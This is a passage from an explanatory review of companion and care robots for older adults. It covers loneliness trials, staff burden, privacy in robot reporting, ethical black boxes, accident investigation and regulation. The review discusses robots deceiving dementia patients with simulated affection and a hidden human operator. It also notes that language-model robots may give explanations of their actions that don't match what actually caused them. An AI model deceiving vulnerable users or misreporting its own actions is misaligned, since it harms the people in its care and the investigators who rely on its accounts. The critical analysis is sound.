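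The printed confidence interval for the controlled studies is −1.71 to 0.042, which would include no effect. The upper limit is probably missing a minus sign, since the interval should be symmetrical around −0.88 and the reported p-value is below 0.05. Even with that correction, the true average effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, ran one of the few randomised trials in private homes. They recruited lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. Half got BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, for four weeks, and the other half got nothing until the trial ended. Of the 68 people who finished, 64 were women, and the average age was 82.

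On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, the robot group improved by 3.7 points and the control group by 0.6. The difference of 3.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.9. When planning the trial, Murayama and Takase considered a difference of 7 points meaningful, which is above the whole interval. Wellbeing also improved slightly, but depression and contact with friends and family did not clearly change.

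However, people wrote most of the robot's side of the conversation. When a participant spoke to BOCCO emo, the message went to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to speak. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and relatives could send messages too. The trial therefore tested a human befriending service delivered through a robot. To find out what the robot contributed, researchers would need a third group that got the same replies by telephone.

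Robots that generate their own replies have had mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness and depression improved with an AI care robot compared with a control group. In a study of another robot, Hyodol, some groups of users became less lonely, but the change was not statistically significant.

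### Do robots save staff work?

Governments and care providers often want robots because they cannot find enough carers. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, tested the robot seal Paro in six Japanese group homes for people with dementia. Staff put Paro on a table in the common room for an hour, either once or three times a week, and otherwise tried not to get involved. After a month, staff's reported burden had fallen by 3.3 points more in the homes with three weekly sessions than in those with one (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.3). Residents' symptoms also improved more in the homes with three sessions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

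This evidence is encouraging but weak. The trial had no group without Paro, and the pandemic ended it early, with 85 residents in the analysis instead of the planned 147. The two groups also differed widely at the start, with average burden scores of 5.8 in the three-session homes and 9.5 in the others. A senior care worker in each home supplied the scores and presumably knew how often residents had sessions with Paro. One of the researchers works at the institute that developed Paro.

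The score also measures how heavily residents' symptoms weigh on staff, not how much work staff do. Staff had to learn to maintain Paro, bring it out, announce it, stop anyone from monopolising it and put it away. Finding out whether Paro saves labour would require timing these tasks and comparing them with the work that staff no longer had to do.

*Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (2026) describes a longer trial with a similar measure. Among 103 nursing-home residents, the companion robot Kabochan reduced caregivers' distress about residents' symptoms by week 16. The symptoms returned after the researchers removed the robot. This pattern is better evidence that the robot caused the improvement than a before-and-after comparison alone would be, but the trial also did not measure hours of work.

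Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend judging robots in care by practical measures, including false alarms per day, recovery time after a fault, and staff workload. They warn that staff may switch off a technically capable system if its alerts disrupt their routine. If trials reported these figures alongside mood scores, care homes could decide much more easily what to buy.

### ElliQ and the 95% figure

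The tabletop companion ElliQ has reached far more homes than most robots in the trials, but the published evidence about it comes largely from its maker, Intuition Robotics. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), which has company employees among its authors, reports a survey of people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days through programmes run by health and ageing organisations. Of the 173 who replied, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people.

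The survey had no control group, and 105 of the 278 people approached did not reply. Those who replied had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. If none of the non-respondents felt less lonely, the 80% would fall to about 50%. ElliQ also asked the survey questions itself, and someone who sees the robot as a friend may be reluctant to tell it that it hasn't helped.

Sources report a 95% figure for ElliQ in two different ways. Broadbent and colleagues cite the New York State Office for the Aging as reporting a 95% reduction in loneliness among 107 users, while UTMB attributes to ElliQ's maker the claim that 95% of participants reported decreased loneliness. The first claim implies that loneliness almost vanished, while the second would be true if nearly everyone felt slightly less lonely. The second is much more plausible, but without a comparison group neither shows that ElliQ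 was responsible.

Broadbent and colleagues called for randomised trials. A state-funded UTMB study will give people aged 65 and over an ElliQ robot at home for about eight weeks. Its leader, Melissa Morrow, wants to learn how people use the robot and considers it a finding if ElliQ doesn't fit into someone's life.

ElliQ starts conversations several times a day to relieve loneliness, but Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that this surprised or annoyed some users. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (2024) cites other studies in which people found unprompted talk intrusive, rude or patronising, or felt that it threatened their independence. Broadbent and colleagues found that ElliQ suits people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active.

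### One couple in New Hampshire

The Stretch 4 robot in a New Hampshire apartment talks and also drives up to the husband several times a day. ABC News reports that the wife, who has disabilities herself and uses a motorised wheelchair, could not find enough home-care workers. After the couple's second service dog died, she wrote to a robotics professor at the nearby university to ask about robotic dogs, and the couple ended up with the Stretch 4 instead.

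For this couple, the alternative to the robot may be no help at all, a situation that none of the care-home trials reproduces. Even a reminder that works only some of the time could be valuable to them. But they have a robotics laboratory close by, while most buyers would have to rely on a telephone helpline. Their experience shows that a mobile robot can be useful in a real home, but it does not show how often one would be.

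The laboratory had asked groups of older adults in memory-care units what kind of home robot they wanted, and many preferred one that looked like a pet. Professor Momotaz Begum says the team learned over time that looks don't matter. First reactions to a picture or demonstration, including those recorded in attitude surveys, may therefore be a poor guide to what people will accept after living with a robot.

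### What residents, staff and relatives want

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) examines a robot planned for a Swiss nursing home that would find a resident, remind them about a therapy appointment, walk with them to the therapy room and hand them over to the therapist. The researchers held interviews and two focus groups with 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. For each of the robot's tasks, interviewees first described what mattered to them, then chose the three most important values from a set of 14 cards.

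Participants mentioned all 14 values, and the researchers added eight more from what people said, including collaboration, efficiency and humour. Competence came up most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Counting mentions is a poor way to rank values, however. Autonomy came up less often, but the researchers point out that it mattered mainly at one moment, when a resident refuses to go.

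At that moment, everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade the person first, although all agreed that the resident should have the last word. One relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." A therapist said that staff always try at least twice, and that the hard part is sensing whether a resident is wavering or has made up their mind. A designer could easily limit the robot to two attempts, but getting it to recognise a wavering resident would be much harder.

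Residents also disagreed among themselves. One was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission. Relatives objected to the robot having information about the family, because it might repeat something hurtful in the corridor. Designers who consulted only the robot's direct users could have missed this objection.

The study covers one nursing home and only five residents, and participants discussed a robot they had not lived with. A member of the care staff sat in on the residents' focus group, which may have made it awkward for residents to say things they did not want staff to hear.

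People in private homes have some of the same worries. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes interviews in which 17 people in London and eight people with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka discussed a companion robot. They thought it could provide companionship but worried about privacy, control over their data and the loss of human contact.

### When the robot reports to the nurse

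The sharpest conflict in the Swiss study was over what the robot should pass on. Caregivers and therapists wanted it to report on a resident's condition at each handover, including how the therapy went. One resident, explaining why trust mattered, expected anything said to the robot to stay confidential. Caregivers broadly agreed that conversations should be confidential, but made an exception for information about a resident's physical and psychological condition. Zhong and Schmiedel infer that residents could come to feel that staff were watching them through the robot.

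Both wishes are reasonable. Suppose a resident tells the robot on the way to therapy that she felt dizzy this morning. If the nurse knew, she might check the resident's medication and prevent a fall. But the resident may not tell the nurse because she fears losing permission to walk alone. If the resident learns that the robot reports such remarks, she will probably stop making them, and the nurse will lose the information anyway.

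Zhong and Schmiedel give priority to privacy. The robot should notice that the resident is unwell and ask whether it may tell the staff. Engineers can turn much of this into a requirement:

always (robot tells r about i → r may know i).

Here r is a recipient, such as the day nurse, and i is an item of information, such as dizziness. The statement "r may know i" becomes true when the resident agrees and false when she changes her mind. A model checker could search for any sequence of events in which the robot tells r about i without her consent, for example when she withdraws consent while a message is waiting to be sent.

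This formula still allows a leak. Suppose the robot asks only when it thinks something is wrong, she says no, and it records "resident declined to share health information". It has not mentioned dizziness, but the nurse now knows that there is something to find out. A stronger requirement would be:

> If two walks differ only in what the resident has kept private, staff receive the same messages at the same times.

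An ordinary temporal-logic formula describes one execution at a time, so it cannot express this requirement, which compares two. Engineers can instead run two copies of the model side by side and search for a difference in the messages, which would catch the revealing note.

The home would then need exceptions. Staff should presumably be alerted at once if the resident collapses, whatever she has agreed to, although the alert could give only her location and say that she needs help. Zhong and Schmiedel also want the robot to tell staff when a resident refuses therapy or insists on walking back alone. Under their proposal, the robot sends these reports without asking her. Reporting that she refused therapy reveals little, because the therapist would notice her absence anyway. But reporting that she is walking back alone could lead staff to intervene in a decision that the robot has just accepted.

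| What the home promises | What engineers can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The robot shares a symptom only with consent | No message goes out without a recorded yes | Whether she understood the question and felt free to say no |
| Staff cannot work out what she kept private | Messages are the same whatever she withheld | What staff can see for themselves |
| Staff hear quickly if she collapses | An alert follows detection within a set time | Whether the robot recognises a collapse |
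| She does not feel watched | Nothing directly | Whether she does, which somebody has to ask her |

The resident could still be miserable even if the second column were perfect. She depends on the people who would receive the report, so she may say yes to avoid seeming difficult. Asking her every time respects her choice but could feel like an interrogation. Asking once is less tiresome, but a person with dementia may not remember agreeing. No formula can settle which is better for her, but the home could try each for a few weeks and see whether she keeps talking to the robot.

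Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe the same conflict more generally between clinicians, who want detailed data, and residents, who want firm limits. They recommend storing summaries instead of raw recordings and showing clearly when the robot is sensing and who can see the results. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier project on detecting falls in the bathroom, in which caregivers thought watching was necessary and medical staff worried about dignity. Its designers chose software that analyses the position of a person's joints without storing the camera's images, though some people may still object to being monitored in the bath.

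Products already on the market can be less careful about consent. In the ElliQ programmes, the company collected all usage and interaction data for research and product improvement, and users consented through the privacy policy and terms of service. Broadbent and colleagues also describe a weekly activity report that patients can share with their doctors. Users may welcome this report but still be surprised by how much the company records.

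### Comfort and deception

Paro moves and cries like a young animal that enjoys attention. Critics object that it enjoys nothing, and that a person with dementia may be unable to keep this in mind. The person's comfort then depends on a false belief that others have led them to hold. The principle of double effect would forbid this, as it forbade the lie to Mr Smith, because the false belief is the means to the benefit. Zhong and Schmiedel list deception among the possible harms of care robots, along with emotional attachment, the loss of human contact and treating older people as objects.

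Defenders answer that robot animals give real comfort, and that people can love a puppet without believing it is alive. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, who are enthusiastic about companion robots, think the robots relieve loneliness because people see their gestures as signs of companionship and care. They and the critics therefore disagree about whether it matters that the robots work this way, but largely agree that they do.

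Dementia makes the disagreement harder to resolve. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* (2025) cites a review in which Paro appeared to help people with advanced dementia more than others. Kim and Jeon describe a Norwegian trial in which quality of life improved only among residents with severe dementia. If these findings are right, Paro is most helpful to people with severe dementia, who are the least able to understand that it is a robot. A rule that only people who know this may have one would then exclude those who could benefit most.

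Anyone who defends simulated affection by its benefits has to show that the simulation produces them. In the Australian trial, a switched-off Paro was about as good as an active one for mood and agitation over the ten weeks, which suggests that a care home should usually try a soft toy first. However, the active Paro did give more pleasure in the first week, and some residents may take even a motionless seal for a live animal. Moyle and colleagues also did not measure what residents believed the seal was, which is what the deception argument most depends on.

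BOCCO emo raises the opposite worry, that the user may think she is confiding in a machine when a stranger on the night shift is reading her words. Staff could easily avoid this deception by telling her, and reminding her, who writes the replies. She might even prefer to know that a person is there.

Dignity is partly a separate matter, because someone who knows that Paro is a robot may still find it insulting to be handed a toy. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* raises the question of whether such robots infantilise patients or dehumanise their care, and notes that studies rarely discuss ethics. But many of the older adults whom Begum's laboratory consulted asked for pet-like robots, and refusing them one as undignified would also be patronising. Offering people a robot and accepting their refusal seems more respectful than a general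 rule for or against using them.

The trials show how researchers can handle consent when people cannot fully give it themselves. Moyle and colleagues got written consent from residents who could give it and from next of kin for the rest, then asked every resident for verbal assent at each session. Inoue and colleagues got consent from families or guardians, consulted residents verbally where possible, and excluded anyone who disliked the robot seal. Such assent shows that a resident is willing to hold the seal that day, but not that she understands what it is.

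Consent should also cover what happens when the trial ends. Some of the anger in the Australian trial came from residents who had just had their seal taken away, and symptoms returned after the Kabochan robots were removed. Before agreeing to a trial, a family should ask whether the resident can keep the robot afterwards.

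## Accident investigation, standards and the case for deployment

A trial can show how a robot affects people on average, but explaining why one robot failed one person on a particular afternoon takes an accident investigation. As Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robot Accident Investigation*, investigators ask what happened, why, and what to change so that it does not happen again. In aviation, investigations are kept separate from blame. Investigators of major air accidents may use the information they collect only to improve safety, which makes it easier for people to admit mistakes.

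### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The box would store what the robot sensed, decided and did, with the date and time. Charisi and colleagues want it to store the internal states of the robot's ethical governor as well. An investigator could then tell whether a robot like ETHAN ranked its options wrongly or ranked them correctly but from false information.

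Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a first draft specification in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person to contact. A second gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest describe the robot's operation, and each new one overwrites the oldest once storage is full. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

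| Field in an operating record | Required? |
|---|---|
| Date, time, record size and checksum | Yes |
| Motor commands and actual positions | No |
| Camera images and microphone clips | No |
| Wi-Fi status | No |
| The robot's decision and its reason | No |

Most fields are presumably optional because robots have different sensors, but the draft, read literally, would allow a recorder that stores the time every second and nothing about what the robot did. The checksum reveals accidental damage to a record but not tampering, since anyone who edits a record can recalculate the checksum.

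Overwriting could also destroy the evidence. A recorder that holds 86,400 records and writes one a second covers 24 hours. If a neighbour finds the person 30 hours after a fall and the robot has kept running, the record of the fall is gone. The robot could lock its records whenever it detects a fall, but that would not help if it missed the fall.

The camera images and sound clips that would help an investigator most are also the most intrusive for the person living with the robot. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) covers only the data and its format, so it leaves open who may look at the recordings.

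### Why nobody came when Rose fell

*Robot Accident Investigation* includes a fictional example. Rose lives alone in a retirement complex, in a flat with movement sensors and an assistance robot. A neighbour finds her on the kitchen floor. The robot should have raised the alarm, but it is moving about, apparently aimlessly.

The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, the paramedics, the manager of the complex and the cleaner. Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. She had forgotten to put on her fall-alarm bracelet. The cleaner had wiped the whole robot with disinfectant, as the complex required. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the flat's central hub, including when Rose fell, and that its camera data was faulty. It contains no record of a fall, but it shows that the robot had asked aloud several times for help with its connection. Rose probably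 did not understand these requests.

The investigators then draw a graph of causes using why-because analysis, which relies on a but-for test like HERA's. They conclude that there were two accidents. The robot did not cause Rose's fall, but it failed to raise the alarm afterwards. The bracelet, the flat's sensors and the robot's own call for help all depended on the hub.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a flat has three ways of detecting a fall, each of which misses 10% of falls independently. All three would miss only 0.1% of falls. But if every alarm passes through a hub that is down 5% of the time, then

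P(no alarm) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051.

The investigators first recommend a backup connection through the mobile phone network, which would make a large difference, while a fourth detector would make almost none. They also recommend that the robot report a lost connection to an engineer instead of to Rose. Their last recommendation, to advise the cleaner not to disinfect the robot, is less convincing in a building where cleaners disinfect things to control infection. Sensors that can survive disinfectant would be better.

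Winfield and colleagues invented both the accident and its explanation, so the example illustrates the method without testing it. RoboTIPS, the project behind this work, later staged the accident twice, in April and July 2022, with volunteers and a Pepper humanoid robot. Each time, two investigators who had not seen the accident correctly worked out the robot's part in it. Winfield withheld the details of the first investigation because the team planned to repeat it with new volunteers.

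### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

The project published a fuller account of a later exercise in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024). In February 2024, Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged the accident in a laboratory fitted out as a warehouse. The exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn on the arms, was designed for rehabilitation, although the scenario involved lifting boxes.

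Paul, who is wearing the exoskeleton, quarrels with his co-worker Mike, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul's manager advises him to take a break, but he goes back to work without a supervisor. A falling box then hits him in the face and knocks him out. Two investigators interviewed Paul, Mike, a second supervisor, the senior manager, the paramedic and a representative of the manufacturer, and then examined the log.

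| Question | What the witnesses said | What the log showed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said yes, Paul said no | No arm movement, but the muscle-sensor data was missing | Unresolved |
| Why did the box fall? | The manager blamed Paul's nerves; Paul said the exoskeleton stopped responding | Every reading dropped to zero | The exoskeleton lost power |

On the second question, the log provided evidence against a plausible explanation that blamed Paul. Without the log, he might have become what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they did not fully control.

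The log is less conclusive than it looks. It took readings once a second, so it could miss a shove, which can be over in less time. The muscle data was missing because of a real, unplanned fault on the day. The researchers call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but they concede that a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. They recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the robot is on and working. The script included disconnecting the power, so the investigators were right about the power loss. Knowing the true answer is the great advantage of a staged accident, but one run of each scenario is little evidence of how often investigators would get it right.

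Afterwards, the investigators thought they should have read the log before the interviews, so that they could ask better questions. They also saw a risk in doing so, since a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

### Robots and people as witnesses

A robot with a language model could tell investigators what it did. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues advise against taking such an account at face value. An explanation a robot gives after the event may not match the process that led to its action, and judges may believe it because they expect machines to be accurate. Salvini and colleagues add that British courts presume a computer was working properly unless somebody shows otherwise. A family challenging the robot's account would need an expert, and perhaps help from the manufacturer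 they were suing.

Human witnesses have a different weakness. Investigators told Salvini and colleagues that people describe social robots as they would a person or an animal, for example as shy or behaving oddly. Rose's paramedic similarly described the robot as moving aimlessly, when it might have been searching for a better signal. The log could confirm this only if it included the optional Wi-Fi field. In online interviews for *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) asked people to play witnesses to a version of Rose's accident in which her bruises match an impact from the robot, so the robot may have caused her fall.

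### Real accidents and where to report them

There is very little public information about accidents with care robots. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues found 43 robot accidents in American workplace records going back to 1984, 29 of them fatal. For surgical robots, they cite a study of 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, which included 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths in more than 1.75 million operations. That is about eight reported deaths per 100,000 operations, although a report does not prove that the robot was at fault. Among robots that mix with the public, excluding cars, they knew of only one accident, in which a security robot bruised a child's leg in a shopping centre. They knew about it only because the press had reported it.

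Journalists also revealed two later incidents with robot vacuum cleaners. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of the Roomba, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up on social media. In 2024, hackers took control of Ecovacs machines in several American homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. A care robot has better cameras and goes into more rooms. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) sorts incidents into recurring patterns, but is meant mainly for workers and their managers.

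Nobody can calculate an accident rate for care robots without knowing how many are in use and how often they fail. The English health service, by contrast, receives more than two million reports a year of safety incidents, most of which caused little or no harm.

In England, a care home could report a robot accident to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care providers, or to the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces. Winfield and colleagues doubted that either had the expertise to investigate one. If the robot counts as a medical device, reports also go to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). If an ordinary robot caused an accident in a private home, Winfield and colleagues thought the family could turn only to the manufacturer, which may have kept no log.

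### What the rules require

None of the main standards and laws requires a manufacturer to prove that a care robot behaves ethically.

| Rule | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Voluntary standard, under revision | Physical safety, including harm from wrong autonomous decisions |
| BS 8611:2023 | Voluntary guidance | Assessing ethical risks, such as deception and loss of privacy |
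| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary standard from 2021 | Measurable levels of transparency for users, investigators and others |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 | Safety of machines, including some that learn |
| EU AI Act | Law, applies in stages | Banned practices, disclosure, and duties for high-risk AI |
| UK medical-device rules | Law, for devices with a medical purpose | Safety, performance and reporting of serious incidents |

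The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them, but not toys or medical robots. The revision covers commercial as well as personal service robots and still excludes medical ones. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed the revision as a final draft awaiting approval. According to ISS, Serbia's standards institute, that draft was registered in July 2025. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar page from the testing company Intertek, already refers to an updated "EN ISO 13482:2026", so the new edition may be out.

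Of the standards, BS 8611 deals most directly with ethics. Its first edition, from 2016, listed 20 ethical hazards, with advice on how to reduce each one and check that the measures work. *RoboTed* (2020) applies this kind of assessment to a robot teddy bear. BS 8611 is guidance, so manufacturers don't have to follow it. IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5. At level 3 for users, the robot can briefly explain, when asked, what it has just done.

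The Machinery Regulation requires something like a black box in machines whose safety functions rely on software that keeps learning. These machines must be able to record data about their safety-related decisions, and that data must remain available for a year. The purpose is to let authorities check compliance, so this provision gives Rose's family no right to see the data.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A companion robot that frightened its owner into buying a subscription might break this rule. Since August 2026, people must also be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI. The heavier duties, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, apply to a robot only if it counts as high-risk. For AI in products such as machinery, these duties were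 originally due to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028, so manufacturers need to check which date is in force.

In the UK, the manufacturer's stated purpose largely determines whether a robot is a medical device. A robot sold to monitor a patient's illness probably is one, while the same hardware sold for companionship and reminders may not be. The Care Quality Commission inspects the organisations that provide care, so it does not oversee a robot that a daughter buys for her mother.

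Research has a similar imbalance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with less attention to standards, cybersecurity and ethics.

### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case organises evidence for a regulator or a buyer. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and gives evidence for each. It should also state the conditions in which the claim holds, which engineers call the operational design domain.

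Take the claim that, in a one-person flat with mobile phone coverage, a robot calls for help appropriately after its user falls. "Appropriately" includes respecting a refusal, as in ALMI's fall rule. The evidence below is invented:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The rules give the right response | Residents and carers reviewed them, and a checker found no conflicts | A situation that nobody raised |
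| 2. The software follows the rules | A proof covers every sequence of inputs | The inputs are false |
| 3. The robot recognises a fall and understands the answer | It succeeded in 970 of 1,000 simulations | Real people fall behind furniture and mumble |
| 4. The call gets through and somebody responds | In a field record from 40 homes over six months, every weekly test call got an answer | A real call comes at three in the morning |
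| 5. People rely on the robot only as far as they should | In a user study, 27 of 30 people correctly described its limits | They forget, or stop checking, after a year |

Every step has a gap, but only the third remains unsupported. The simulations show that the robot recognises simulated falls. The field record could show whether it recognises real ones, but only if it includes enough of them. If each user falls once a year on average, 40 homes would produce about 20 falls in six months. Even if the robot detected all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit). To be equally confident that it misses fewer than one fall in 100, the researchers would need it to detect about 300 falls in a row.

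They would also need another way of counting falls, because a robot's log cannot include a fall the robot did not detect, and a user who gets up unaided may tell nobody. A wearable sensor or a weekly telephone call would catch some of these falls.

Rose's robot might have passed the first two steps, but it failed the third and fourth. It would have failed the fourth even with perfect sensors. Building the case beforehand would have required someone to state the assumption that the hub stays connected, and a reviewer could then have questioned it.

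The steps can also concern different properties. In the proof, "fallen" is a belief stored in the software. In the simulation it is the position of a body, and in the field record it is whatever the user or her family reported. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, published in June 2026, leaves open whether different techniques applied to one system verify the same property, and whether overall confidence can be quantified. Corroborative verification, as in the handover experiments with BERT 2, helps to find such mismatches but does not quantify overall confidence.

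### Should certification require a proof?

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* recommends addressing reliability at every stage, from the first requirements to monitoring after deployment. An assurance case should change as the robot and its surroundings do, and should draw on logs of the robot's decisions. For the next ten years, the report proposes shared case studies, common terms, standard scoring and templates for evidence. It predicts reusable patterns for assurance cases in 10 to 20 years and broad acceptance by regulators only after that. AI that writes proofs may speed up the technical work. But families are already buying companion robots, so regulators have to judge them with existing methods.

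Researchers who verify robots differ on how much weight certification should give to proof. ETHAN's designers wanted regulators to accept proofs as evidence, and tests would probably miss rare timing faults like the one that could stop Care-O-bot from asking its follow-up question. But Salehi Fathabadi argues that technically sound proofs don't convince the people who use and buy robots. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, many of whose contributors work on formal methods, takes a middle position. It advises asking first which questions those methods can answer, and combining them with testing, simulation and monitoring.

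Standards in other industries differ on whether formal verification is optional or required. Aviation guidance allows a formal proof to replace some tests of flight software but does not require one. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying computer security, requires formal verification of the design, and few developers attempt it.

It seems reasonable for a regulator to require a proof for the program that decides when to call for help, together with a plain list of everything the proof assumes. That program is small, a mistake in it could kill someone, and proofs about programs of that size now take little effort. If the list includes "the home hub stays connected", the regulator can ask what the robot does if the hub disconnects. Requiring a proof covering the whole robot would be a mistake, because it would exclude every robot that uses a large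 learned model, including ones that help people, and would tempt manufacturers to prove weak statements such as Care-O-bot's medicine formula.
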